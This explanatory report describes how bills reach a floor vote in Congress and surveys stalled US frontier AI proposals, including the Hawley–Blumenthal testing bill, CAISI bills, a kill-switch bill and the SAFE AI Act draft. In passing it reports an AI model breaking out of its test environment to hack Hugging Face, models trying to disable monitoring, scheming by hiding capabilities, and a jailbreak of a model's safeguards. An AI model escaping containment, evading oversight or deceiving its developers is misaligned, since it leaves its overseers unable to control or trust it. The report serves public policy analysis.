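# Federal frontier AI risk bills in Congress that never reached a floor vote

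## How does a bill reach a floor vote in Congress, and where can it stop?

Since 2023, members of both parties in the US Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026, none of the main proposals has had a floor vote, which is a vote of the full House or Senate. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026. None had reached the House floor by September 17. On September 15, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three measures from senators. On December 4, with a month of the Congress left, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three serious frontier AI bills, one of them still a draft.

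A bill may never get a floor vote because most members oppose it, or because one person who controls a schedule never brought it up. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how bills reach a vote.

### Which bills count

These proposals would require developers of frontier models to submit a model to government testing, get a license before training or releasing it, open the company to outside audits, or pay for harm the model does. They are a small part of what Congress has produced on AI. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) picked five from dozens of bills that would regulate the industry or help it grow. Bills with sponsors from both parties matter most, because most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and neither party has had that many seats in these years.

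Texts that no member has formally introduced are also included here. Some are discussion drafts, which sponsors publish for comment before introduction, like the one in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Others are only outlines, like the one in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Neither chamber could have voted on these texts as they stood, so the lack of a vote is much less informative than it would be for a bill that has waited a year on a calendar.

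This report excludes bills on matters surrounding the AI industry, such as data centers and chip export controls, and that affects the result. On September 16, 2026, the House passed a bill on the cost of powering AI data centers, as Santaliz (2026) reported in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*. House leaders can therefore find floor time for AI bills when they want to, but they have not found any for bills on the safety of the models themselves.

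Nearly all of these bills use two technical terms. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a bill applies, commonly 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, but it only indirectly measures what a model can do. Catastrophic risk, which most of the rules target, covers mass casualties, very large damage or loss of control of a model, though the exact definition varies by bill.

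Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Ceiling preemption bars states from keeping stricter rules than the federal ones, while floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state rules stand. The June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would displace stronger state laws. The choice matters politically because the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to protect state AI laws.

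### From introduction to the committee's vote

The standard guide to the procedure is *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so a president or company that wants one must find a member to introduce it. A House member submits the text electronically or puts it in a wooden box on the House floor, a senator hands it to the clerks, and the bill gets a number beginning with H.R. or S. Nobody stops bills at this stage, so a long list of introduced AI bills shows little beyond interest in the subject.

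The next step is referral to committee. In the House, the Speaker, who leads the majority party, sends the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian. One committee takes the lead, and each may work only on its own portion. The Senate normally sends a bill to the single committee whose subject predominates. Referral matters for AI bills because their sponsors disagree about which part of the government should do the work. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one bill that relies on the Commerce Department, another that relies on the Energy Department, and a third that would give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order models shut down. A House bill that involves several departments may have to satisfy several committees.

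The committee chair, always a member of the majority party, is the first person with real power to stop a bill, usually by taking no action on it. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair picks the few that get formal attention. The rest get no hearing and no vote, and the chair doesn't have to explain why.

Once the chair picks a bill, the committee may hold an optional hearing, where agencies, companies and advocates testify and members question them. The main step is the markup, a meeting where members offer amendments and then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair normally also chooses the text the committee considers, which can be a new draft instead of the sponsor's version. Chairs rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so a bill without enough support is usually left off the agenda rather than voted down. Subcommittees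 may hold their own hearings and markups, but only the full committee can send a bill to the chamber.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports on one such markup, in June 2026, when the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. CAISI is the Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

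A bill that a committee approves at a markup has not yet reached the floor. Once the committee votes yes, the bill is "ordered reported". It becomes "reported" only when the committee files it with the chamber, often with a written report that explains the provisions, records the committee's votes and estimates the cost. The filing can come some time after the vote. Headlines about a bill that has "cleared committee" usually refer to the vote, so the committee may not have filed the bill yet.

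A bill reported by a committee goes onto a calendar, a list of bills that the chamber may take up. Many bills stay there until the Congress ends. Less commonly, leaders can bring up a bill that no committee has reported, so a committee chair can block a bill only as long as the chamber's leaders allow it.

### The House floor

In the House the majority party's leaders largely decide what members vote on. They have two ordinary ways of bringing up a bill.

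The House passes most bills under "suspension of the rules". This procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires two thirds of those voting, which is 290 if all 435 members vote. It suits bills that few people oppose. A frontier AI bill could pass this way only with many votes from both parties, and only if House leaders scheduled it.

A House bill that does not come up under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds vote to pass, needs a special rule. This is a resolution that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer on that bill. The Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, writes the rule. The Congressional Research Service describes the committee as generally an arm of the leadership, so the bill depends on the Speaker's allies. The House votes on the rule first, and if the rule fails,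 the bill does not come up. If the rule passes, members debate and amend the bill, the minority may move to send it back to committee, and the bill needs only a simple majority to pass.

House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition. Once a bill has sat in committee for 30 legislative days (days on which the House is in session), any member can file a petition to remove it from the committee. If 218 members sign, a majority of the whole House, the House can vote on the matter after a further short wait, even if its leaders object. Leaders still have influence over their own members, whose signatures are public, and signing against one's own Speaker is a more hostile act than cosponsoring a bill. A successful petition secures only a House vote, and the Senate can still ignore the result.

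Control of the schedule includes whether the House meets at all. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the House went home early in September 2026 and was not due back until after the November elections. No bill could get a House vote in those weeks, however many members supported it.

### The Senate floor

The Senate majority leader has fewer formal tools than the Speaker of the House, and individual senators have far more than individual representatives. Senators can agree in two ways to take up a bill, which they must do before debating it.

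The quick way for the Senate to take up or pass a bill is unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up the bill, or to pass it immediately, and if nobody objects it happens without a roll call. A single objection ends the attempt. Senators often tell their leader in advance that they would object, which is known as placing a hold, and the leader then does not ask. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An objection like that shows the objector's position but leaves the other senators' views unrecorded.

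The slow way to bring a bill to the Senate floor begins with a motion to proceed, which the majority leader usually makes. Senators can debate that motion, and then the bill itself, without limit, and Senate rules give a simple majority no way to stop them. Using debate to block a bill like this is called a filibuster. To end one, 16 senators sign a cloture motion, which limits debate. The Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three fifths of the Senate agree (usually 60 votes), debate can run for at most another 30 hours. Final passage then takes a simple majority, but supporters of a contested bill may need 60 votes twice, once to take up the bill and again to end debate on it.

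These steps take days of floor time, which is the majority leader's scarcest resource. A leader who doubts that a bill has 60 votes therefore has little reason to bring it to the floor. The bill then stops without a recorded vote, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had 58 supporters or 30.

Senate amendments, unlike those in the House, generally need not relate to the bill under debate, so a senator whose AI bill has stalled can try to add its text to another bill that is advancing.

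### The defense bill as a vehicle

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, is the usual vehicle for measures that would struggle to pass alone. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members treat it as a bill that must pass. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, members of both parties were pressing to add tighter chip export controls to the final text (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress could attach a testing or audit requirement for AI developers in the same way.

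On this route, the two chambers have to agree on one text. The senior members of the armed services committees and the party leaders who negotiate it can drop a provision in private, even one that a chamber has already passed. If the negotiators produce a formal conference report, neither chamber can amend it, and members vote yes or no on the whole report.

An AI rule inside the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) could become law without a floor vote of its own. A senator who voted for the defense bill might have disliked the AI section or never read it, so only a separate roll call on an amendment would show where members stood on the rule.

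### The president and the end of a Congress

Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds. Much of the effect of a president's opposition therefore comes before any vote, since congressional leaders of the president's party have little to gain from passing a bill that the White House will reject. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump was dismissing the urgency of federal AI regulation while several bipartisan proposals awaited floor time.

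The last obstacle is time. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of it dies, even if it is on the calendar or has passed the House and is waiting in the Senate. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the new bill starts over with a new number, a new referral and another wait for a markup. The unpassed AI bills of the 118th Congress (2023–2024) died this way. The 119th Congress gives way to the 120th on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, as noted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

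That changes who decides which bills advance. Democrats will chair every committee, Representative Hakeem Jeffries is due to become Speaker, and Senator Chuck Schumer remains leader of the Senate Democrats. Lau and colleagues put the new margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A united Democratic House could pass an AI bill under a special rule without Republican votes. Under suspension of the rules, the bill would need 31 votes beyond those 259 if every member voted. In the Senate, Democrats would be four votes short of ending a filibuster and eleven short of overriding a veto, and one senator could still block a request for unanimous consent.

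## What would the bills on government testing of AI models have required?

The bills on government testing of AI models differ on whether developers would have to take part. One, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make testing mandatory and fine companies at least $1 million for each day they failed to comply. The others would write the Commerce Department's existing testing office, now called CAISI, into law and keep testing voluntary. Committees approved one of these voluntary bills in 2024 and another in 2026. There is no record of a markup of the mandatory bill.

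### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley introduced the mandatory bill, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program inside the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

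The duty to take part in testing would fall on anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, if its training used more than 10^26 operations. This would include a company that bought the system from someone else. A company would become a covered developer as soon as it took steps to start such a training run, so the duty would begin before the model existed.

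The bill would cover AI systems based only on the amount of computation used to train them. A model that reached the same ability with computation below the threshold would be exempt from the program, however dangerous it was, and better training methods make this more likely each year. The bill partly allows for this by requiring the Secretary to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning more ability from the same computation, when making recommendations to Congress. But a new definition of the covered systems would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

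Besides taking part, a developer would have to give the Secretary anything the Secretary requested to run the program. The bill lists the system's underlying code, its training data, the software that implements it, detailed information about its architecture and training, and its weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and the right software can run the model. The Secretary could therefore obtain a complete working copy of a company's main product.

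No developer could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Deploying means selling the system, releasing it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing an open-source model but not using a system inside the company. Anyone who failed to take part or violated the ban on deployment would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no maximum fine, names no official to impose it and provides no way to appeal it.

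The program's testers would gather data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", or deceiving the system's designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Such erosion is much harder to measure in a laboratory than an attempt to get around a shutdown command.

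The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The term covers a system that subverts oversight or pursues goals its designers did not intend, but also one that merely behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, the definition would include an ordinary software fault. This breadth does less harm than it might, because the definition determines what testers look for, and the bill does not penalize a developer when a test finds an incident. A later law that did penalize incidents would need a much narrower definition.

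The bill defines superintelligence separately, as AI that meets, or could easily be modified to meet, three criteria. It can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and it can potentially change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. The program would help Congress judge whether systems now under control could become superintelligent. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would also draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". That phrase is unusual in a Republican senator's bill, though the bill would only require the department to consider the option.

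The bill would also have required the Secretary to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. If the department took the full 90 days to start the testing program, it would have 270 days of testing on which to base the recommendation. The recommendation would have to cover standards, certification, licensing, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and whether the work needs a new office or agency. The Secretary would update it at least once a year. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

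### One developer, from training to release

If the bill had been law for a year, a company planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, would have to join the program once it took steps to begin the run. The Energy Department could then ask for the training data and the model's design, and later for the finished weights.

Testers would then try to break the model's safeguards. The bill calls for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers and for methods that match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) expected in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. Afterward, the company would get a formal report on the risks and on the safety measures the testers had examined.

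If the report found that a model had tried to disable its monitoring in some of the tests, the department could recommend ways to contain it, but could not order the company to adopt them or forbid the release. A company that had taken part in the testing and supplied what the Secretary requested could still sell the model. S. 2938 differs from a licensing law mainly because it does not require a model to pass the tests.

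A company that withheld the weights, released the model anyway, and complied after 30 days of sales would owe at least $30 million for those days, plus at least $1 million for each earlier day it had withheld the weights. A full year of refusal would cost at least $365 million. The largest developers might find that bearable, so the deterrent would depend on how far the fine exceeded the minimum.

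A company that kept a model for its own staff would not violate the bar on deployment, since nobody outside the company would have access. It would still have to take part in the program and answer the Secretary's requests.

The bill's duties would apply from the day of enactment, but the program might not exist for another 90 days. The bill leaves unclear whether a company could release a covered model before there was a program to take part in. Committees usually fix such gaps during markup.

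### A bill for the Energy Department in the Commerce Committee

S. 2938 has not advanced that far. The Senate referred it to the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee because its main subject is AI. The Energy Department would carry out the bill, but a different committee oversees that department, so Commerce Committee senators would have to ask outside their committee's usual territory to learn whether the department could do the job.

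The U.S. Senate record lists the bill's introduction and this referral, both on September 29, 2025, and no later action. Solender reported that nearly a year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote. The committee's chair in this Congress, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, objected to a much milder testing bill in 2024.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act and the end of 2024

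The milder bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), would have established the AI Safety Institute in law. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced it in April 2024 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. President Biden had created it without legislation, so a later president could have closed it without asking Congress.

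According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the institute would have developed measurement methods, voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced models. NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department would have run shared test facilities with private companies to evaluate the most complex models. These provisions would not have required developers to submit their models. The rest of the bill had little to do with safety. It would have offered prizes for solving hard technical problems, opened government datasets to AI developers, and sought an alliance on standards with other technologically advanced democracies. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and cosponsor, also valued its effort to identify regulatory barriers to AI innovation.

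The committee approved the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) on July 31, 2024, by voice vote, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. More than 45 companies, technology organizations and AI safety groups had urged the committee to act that week. The bill's sponsors were four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent. One of the Democrats was Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, who controlled the Senate's schedule.

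It still failed because of the route its supporters chose. After the November 2024 elections, they had a few weeks left and another reason to act, because Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the Biden order behind the institute. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found members of both parties in both chambers optimistic, especially Republicans. One option was to attach it to the annual defense bill.

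The armed services committees released the final text of the defense bill on December 7. Observers had expected it to be the last chance to pass AI legislation in that Congress, but it left out many AI bills, according to the National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). Five days later, Axios (2024) reported that a few Republican senators, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures, such as the Future of AI Innovation Act, out of must-pass legislation. Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, saw these bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach.

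Axios reported the holdouts' reasons only in general terms, and the defense bill negotiations were private, so outsiders can't be sure that Cruz's objection alone kept this measure out. But that is the best-supported explanation. A shortage of votes is unlikely, because the measure had industry support and met no recorded opposition in committee.

Cantwell did not report the bill to the Senate until December 18, 140 days after the committee's vote and 11 days after the release of the defense text. It went onto the Senate calendar that day as number 725, without a written report, according to The Lobby News' tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The bill died when the 118th Congress ended 16 days later, though the tracker still labels it "active". An earlier filing would have put it on the calendar in the autumn, but the same holdouts could still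 have blocked a quick vote.

### The 2026 bills to put CAISI into law

The testing office remained after the bill died, and in 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) linked the change to a shift in the administration's approach. Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on February 26, 2026, as S. 3952, with Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. It would authorize the center to promote voluntary standards and would keep the testbeds with the national laboratories, according to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs.

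The House version moved much faster. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 18, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists among its first cosponsors Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee. The committee marked up the bill a week later, on June 25, and recorded a vote of 29 to 0.

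The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the replacement text that members worked from, would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials. The center would offer to test developers' systems under voluntary agreements, in classified settings where appropriate, for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would also assess models from foreign adversaries and compare their abilities with those of American models.

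H.R. 9363 has no compute threshold. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems the bill covers, based on their characteristics and capabilities, and could update it as the technology changed. A voluntary program can have that flexibility because its definition exposes nobody to a fine. S. 2938 attaches heavy penalties to its definition, which helps explain why changing it would require an act of Congress.

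Information that a company shared would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The director could not make or enforce rules, and the center would close after five years unless Congress extended it.

At the markup, members accepted amendments by voice vote on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own. They disagreed over the center's funding. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called his bill's figure insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment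 to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts the center could hire under special pay rules.

Babin told the committee that the right figure might be higher still, but that members should not set it in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". That suggests he feared losing support later, either on the floor or among the leaders who decide what gets there. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that the right amount would be clearer "when we finally get this bill ready for some floor action", Roll Call reported. He therefore did not regard the bill as finished on the day the committee passed it unanimously.

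Zoe Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, complained in a statement from her office that Republicans had struck down or barred several Democratic proposals at the markup, but she hoped the House would take up the bills before the Congress ended. Nothing had followed by mid-November. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, listed five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors and no action after June 25. The measure could also advance through Obernolte and Lori Trahan's broader draft on frontier AI, which includes a version of it. Nobody on the committee opposed the measure, but many members oppose another provision in that draft, which would override many state AI laws.

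### The case against mandatory testing

Because no committee has marked up S. 2938, its opponents have not had to put objections to its text on record, and their public arguments are more general. Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's stance, after he called for new AI rules at a hearing that month, as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill's text is also open to more specific objections.

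The most obvious objection concerns trade secrets. A copy of a model's weights in government hands is one more copy for a spy or an insider to steal, and the loss could be enormous for a company whose value rests on a few such files. S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, addresses this risk only partly. It provides for classified testing and calls for a secure program, but it has no confidentiality section. Existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but that punishes a leak after it happens and does little against a foreign intelligence service. The Secretary could also request less than the full list of materials and test a model through a company's own systems. The sponsors could meet much of the objection by copying the publication and disclosure limits in H.R. 9363, without weakening the duty to take part.

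It is harder to judge how much the bill would delay releases. Because it sets no passing grade, a company could release a model as soon as it had joined the program and answered every request. But the bill doesn't define "participate" or give the department a deadline for finishing a test. A cautious Secretary could decide that a company had not participated until the testers were done, and a release might then wait for months. A short time limit on testing would remove most of this risk. In their September 2026 letter, the sponsors replied more broadly that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" after AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. That is a good argument for outside testing, but it doesn't show that the tests must come before release. Still, testing an open-source model after release can't prevent its first misuse, and nobody can recall the model once it is released.

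The evidence is mixed on whether the Energy Department is suited to testing AI models. Its laboratories have experience with classified work and nuclear weapons, which would help testers find out whether a model would help someone build such a weapon. Senators from both parties also included the laboratories in the voluntary testing bills. In 2024, Cantwell wanted joint testbeds there to assess the most complex models, and Blackburn praised Oak Ridge, the laboratory in Tennessee. But the Commerce Department already has an office that tests models, and S. 2938 does not mention it. The two departments could test the same system under different rules.

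S. 2938 is weaker on funding. Obernolte thought $20 million a year was too little for a center that tests only willing companies and has no enforcement duties. S. 2938 would make the Energy Department responsible for every developer above the threshold, give it a 90-day deadline and have it design a permanent system of oversight, but the bill authorizes no funds. The department would have to use its existing budget or wait for Congress to provide money.

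The last objection is that testing would gradually lead to full regulation. Opponents can point to the bill's text, which orders the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements, options for hardware monitoring and possibly a new agency, and to provide updates every year. An official whose job is to propose permanent oversight is unlikely to report that none is needed. The sponsors' answer, given in the bill's statement of purpose, is that test data would keep Congress from regulating on guesswork. The Secretary's recommendations would have no legal force, and every further step would need a new law.

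That answer is legally sound, but it would probably not persuade Cruz, who saw a regulatory approach even in the 2024 bill, which required nothing of companies. H.R. 9363 goes much further to reassure such critics. But if a company's own disclosures showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, no government in the United States could use them to regulate the company's related work.

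## Which proposals would have let the government license a model or block its release?

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, S. 2938, a company could sell a model that had failed every test. Other proposals would have let the government stop a model. Some would have required a license, so nobody could train or release a covered model until an official approved it. Others would have let a developer go ahead unless an official ordered it to stop. The difference matters most when the government does nothing, because a model that needs a license then stays off the market.

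### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licenses. On September 8, Senators Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, and Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law, with licensing as its first item.

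The framework called for an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

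The framework set no compute threshold for licensing and did not limit it to catastrophic risks. The same office would have handled a model that might help someone build a weapon and a face-matching program that identified the wrong suspect, which require different expertise. A full bill would have had to separate these jobs, decide where to house the new office, and set penalties and dates.

Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing four days after publishing the framework, where Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing. They never wrote a bill to create the licensing system. Their 2025 bill, S. 2938, kept the testing but would only have had the Secretary of Energy advise Congress on licensing.

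### The Romney group's framework and bill of 2024

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led a second group of senators that proposed a much narrower license in April 2024. The group included Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent. They wanted to guard against the "extreme risks" of AI helping someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, and left bias, jobs and privacy to other laws.

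The framework would have covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or meant for a dangerous field such as bioengineering or cybersecurity. A model trained only to forecast the weather would have been exempt, however much computation its training used.

Under the senators' proposal, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would have to check their customers and report big purchases. Developers would have to notify the government before a large training run and protect the model from theft. They would also need a license before release, and the reviewers could consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were good enough.

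The license would also come in tiers. Reviewers could approve a low-risk model for open release, with weights that anyone could download, and limit a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators did not decide who would review the models, but they offered several options, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

Romney's group sent the framework to Chuck Schumer and the three other senators preparing a plan for AI legislation. Their plan, released a month later, did not include licensing. In it, they asked committees to work out when the government should require testing before release.

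In December 2024 Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the idea into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review covered models before deployment. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, and the risks covered were still weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

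The senators introduced the bill about two weeks before the Congress ended, after negotiators had settled the defense bill. That left too little time for it to get past referral to committee. Romney had not run for another term, so the bill lost its main sponsor on January 3, 2025. The new administration was hostile to the whole approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, contrasts the period when OpenAI openly advocated licensing with a later one when the federal government worried about overregulation and fought state rules on frontier AI.

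### The Lieu–Moran shutdown bill

Two events in the summer of 2026 revived the idea. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

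The government had therefore taken a model off the market without any AI licensing law. It used a tool meant to keep technology from foreigners, which is a poor fit for a safety problem. Americans could misuse the model as easily as anyone else, and they lost access only because the company's systems could not tell them from foreign users.

In July, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said this happened while it was internally testing the system's hacking ability, and that the system included a model it had not yet released. A license required only at release would have come too late to prevent the hack.

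On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch" that lets a person shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control.

The Department of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking a working shutdown switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. These are maximums, so the department could charge very little, whereas S. 2938 sets a minimum fine.

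Lieu and Moran left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies, models and incidents the law would cover. CISA is the part of Homeland Security that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. Congress would not have to write a compute threshold that would soon be out of date, but members would vote without knowing exactly whom they were regulating.

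The bill would not require a license. A company could release a model without government approval, and the government would act only after something had gone wrong. Members who dislike regulation can accept an emergency power like this much more easily, and Moran presented it that way. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guarantees a company can switch off a system it no longer controls.

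### The Senate leaders' talks

By September the Senate's Republican leaders were also discussing giving the government power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Reuters learned from two aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

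Cruz objected in 2024 to writing a voluntary testing office into law, so his part in these talks is a change of position. But the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and they still disagreed over who would run the tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

Outside groups urged the senators to do more. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Thune and Schumer from a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The coalition wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. It also asked for models to be independently examined before companies deployed them "both internally and externally", and for states to keep the right to go further.

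### The SAFE AI Act draft

Eleven weeks later, Representatives Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a draft that would do all of this. They released an outline of the SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act on November 19 and the draft text on December 2. The sponsors called it the "boldest, most comprehensive legislation to date" on the subject in a release carried by Targeted News Service, and Hashim and colleagues also judged it the strongest of the three serious bills under consideration.

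Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them to customers or their own staff. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would also have to write safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations.

H.R. 9363 would not give CAISI any power to make rules. The SAFE draft would let the office tell a company how fast it may proceed.

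This last power is the draft's most original part. CAISI could require a developer to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check the results.

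An evaluator could check a bound on inputs such as the computation a company spends on training, because that can be counted. But better training methods would let companies get around the bound, as they do with a compute threshold. A bound on capabilities would still apply in that case, if the office had a measure of capability that the company could not game and a court would accept. Developers now change their tests every few months because new models keep getting nearly everything right.

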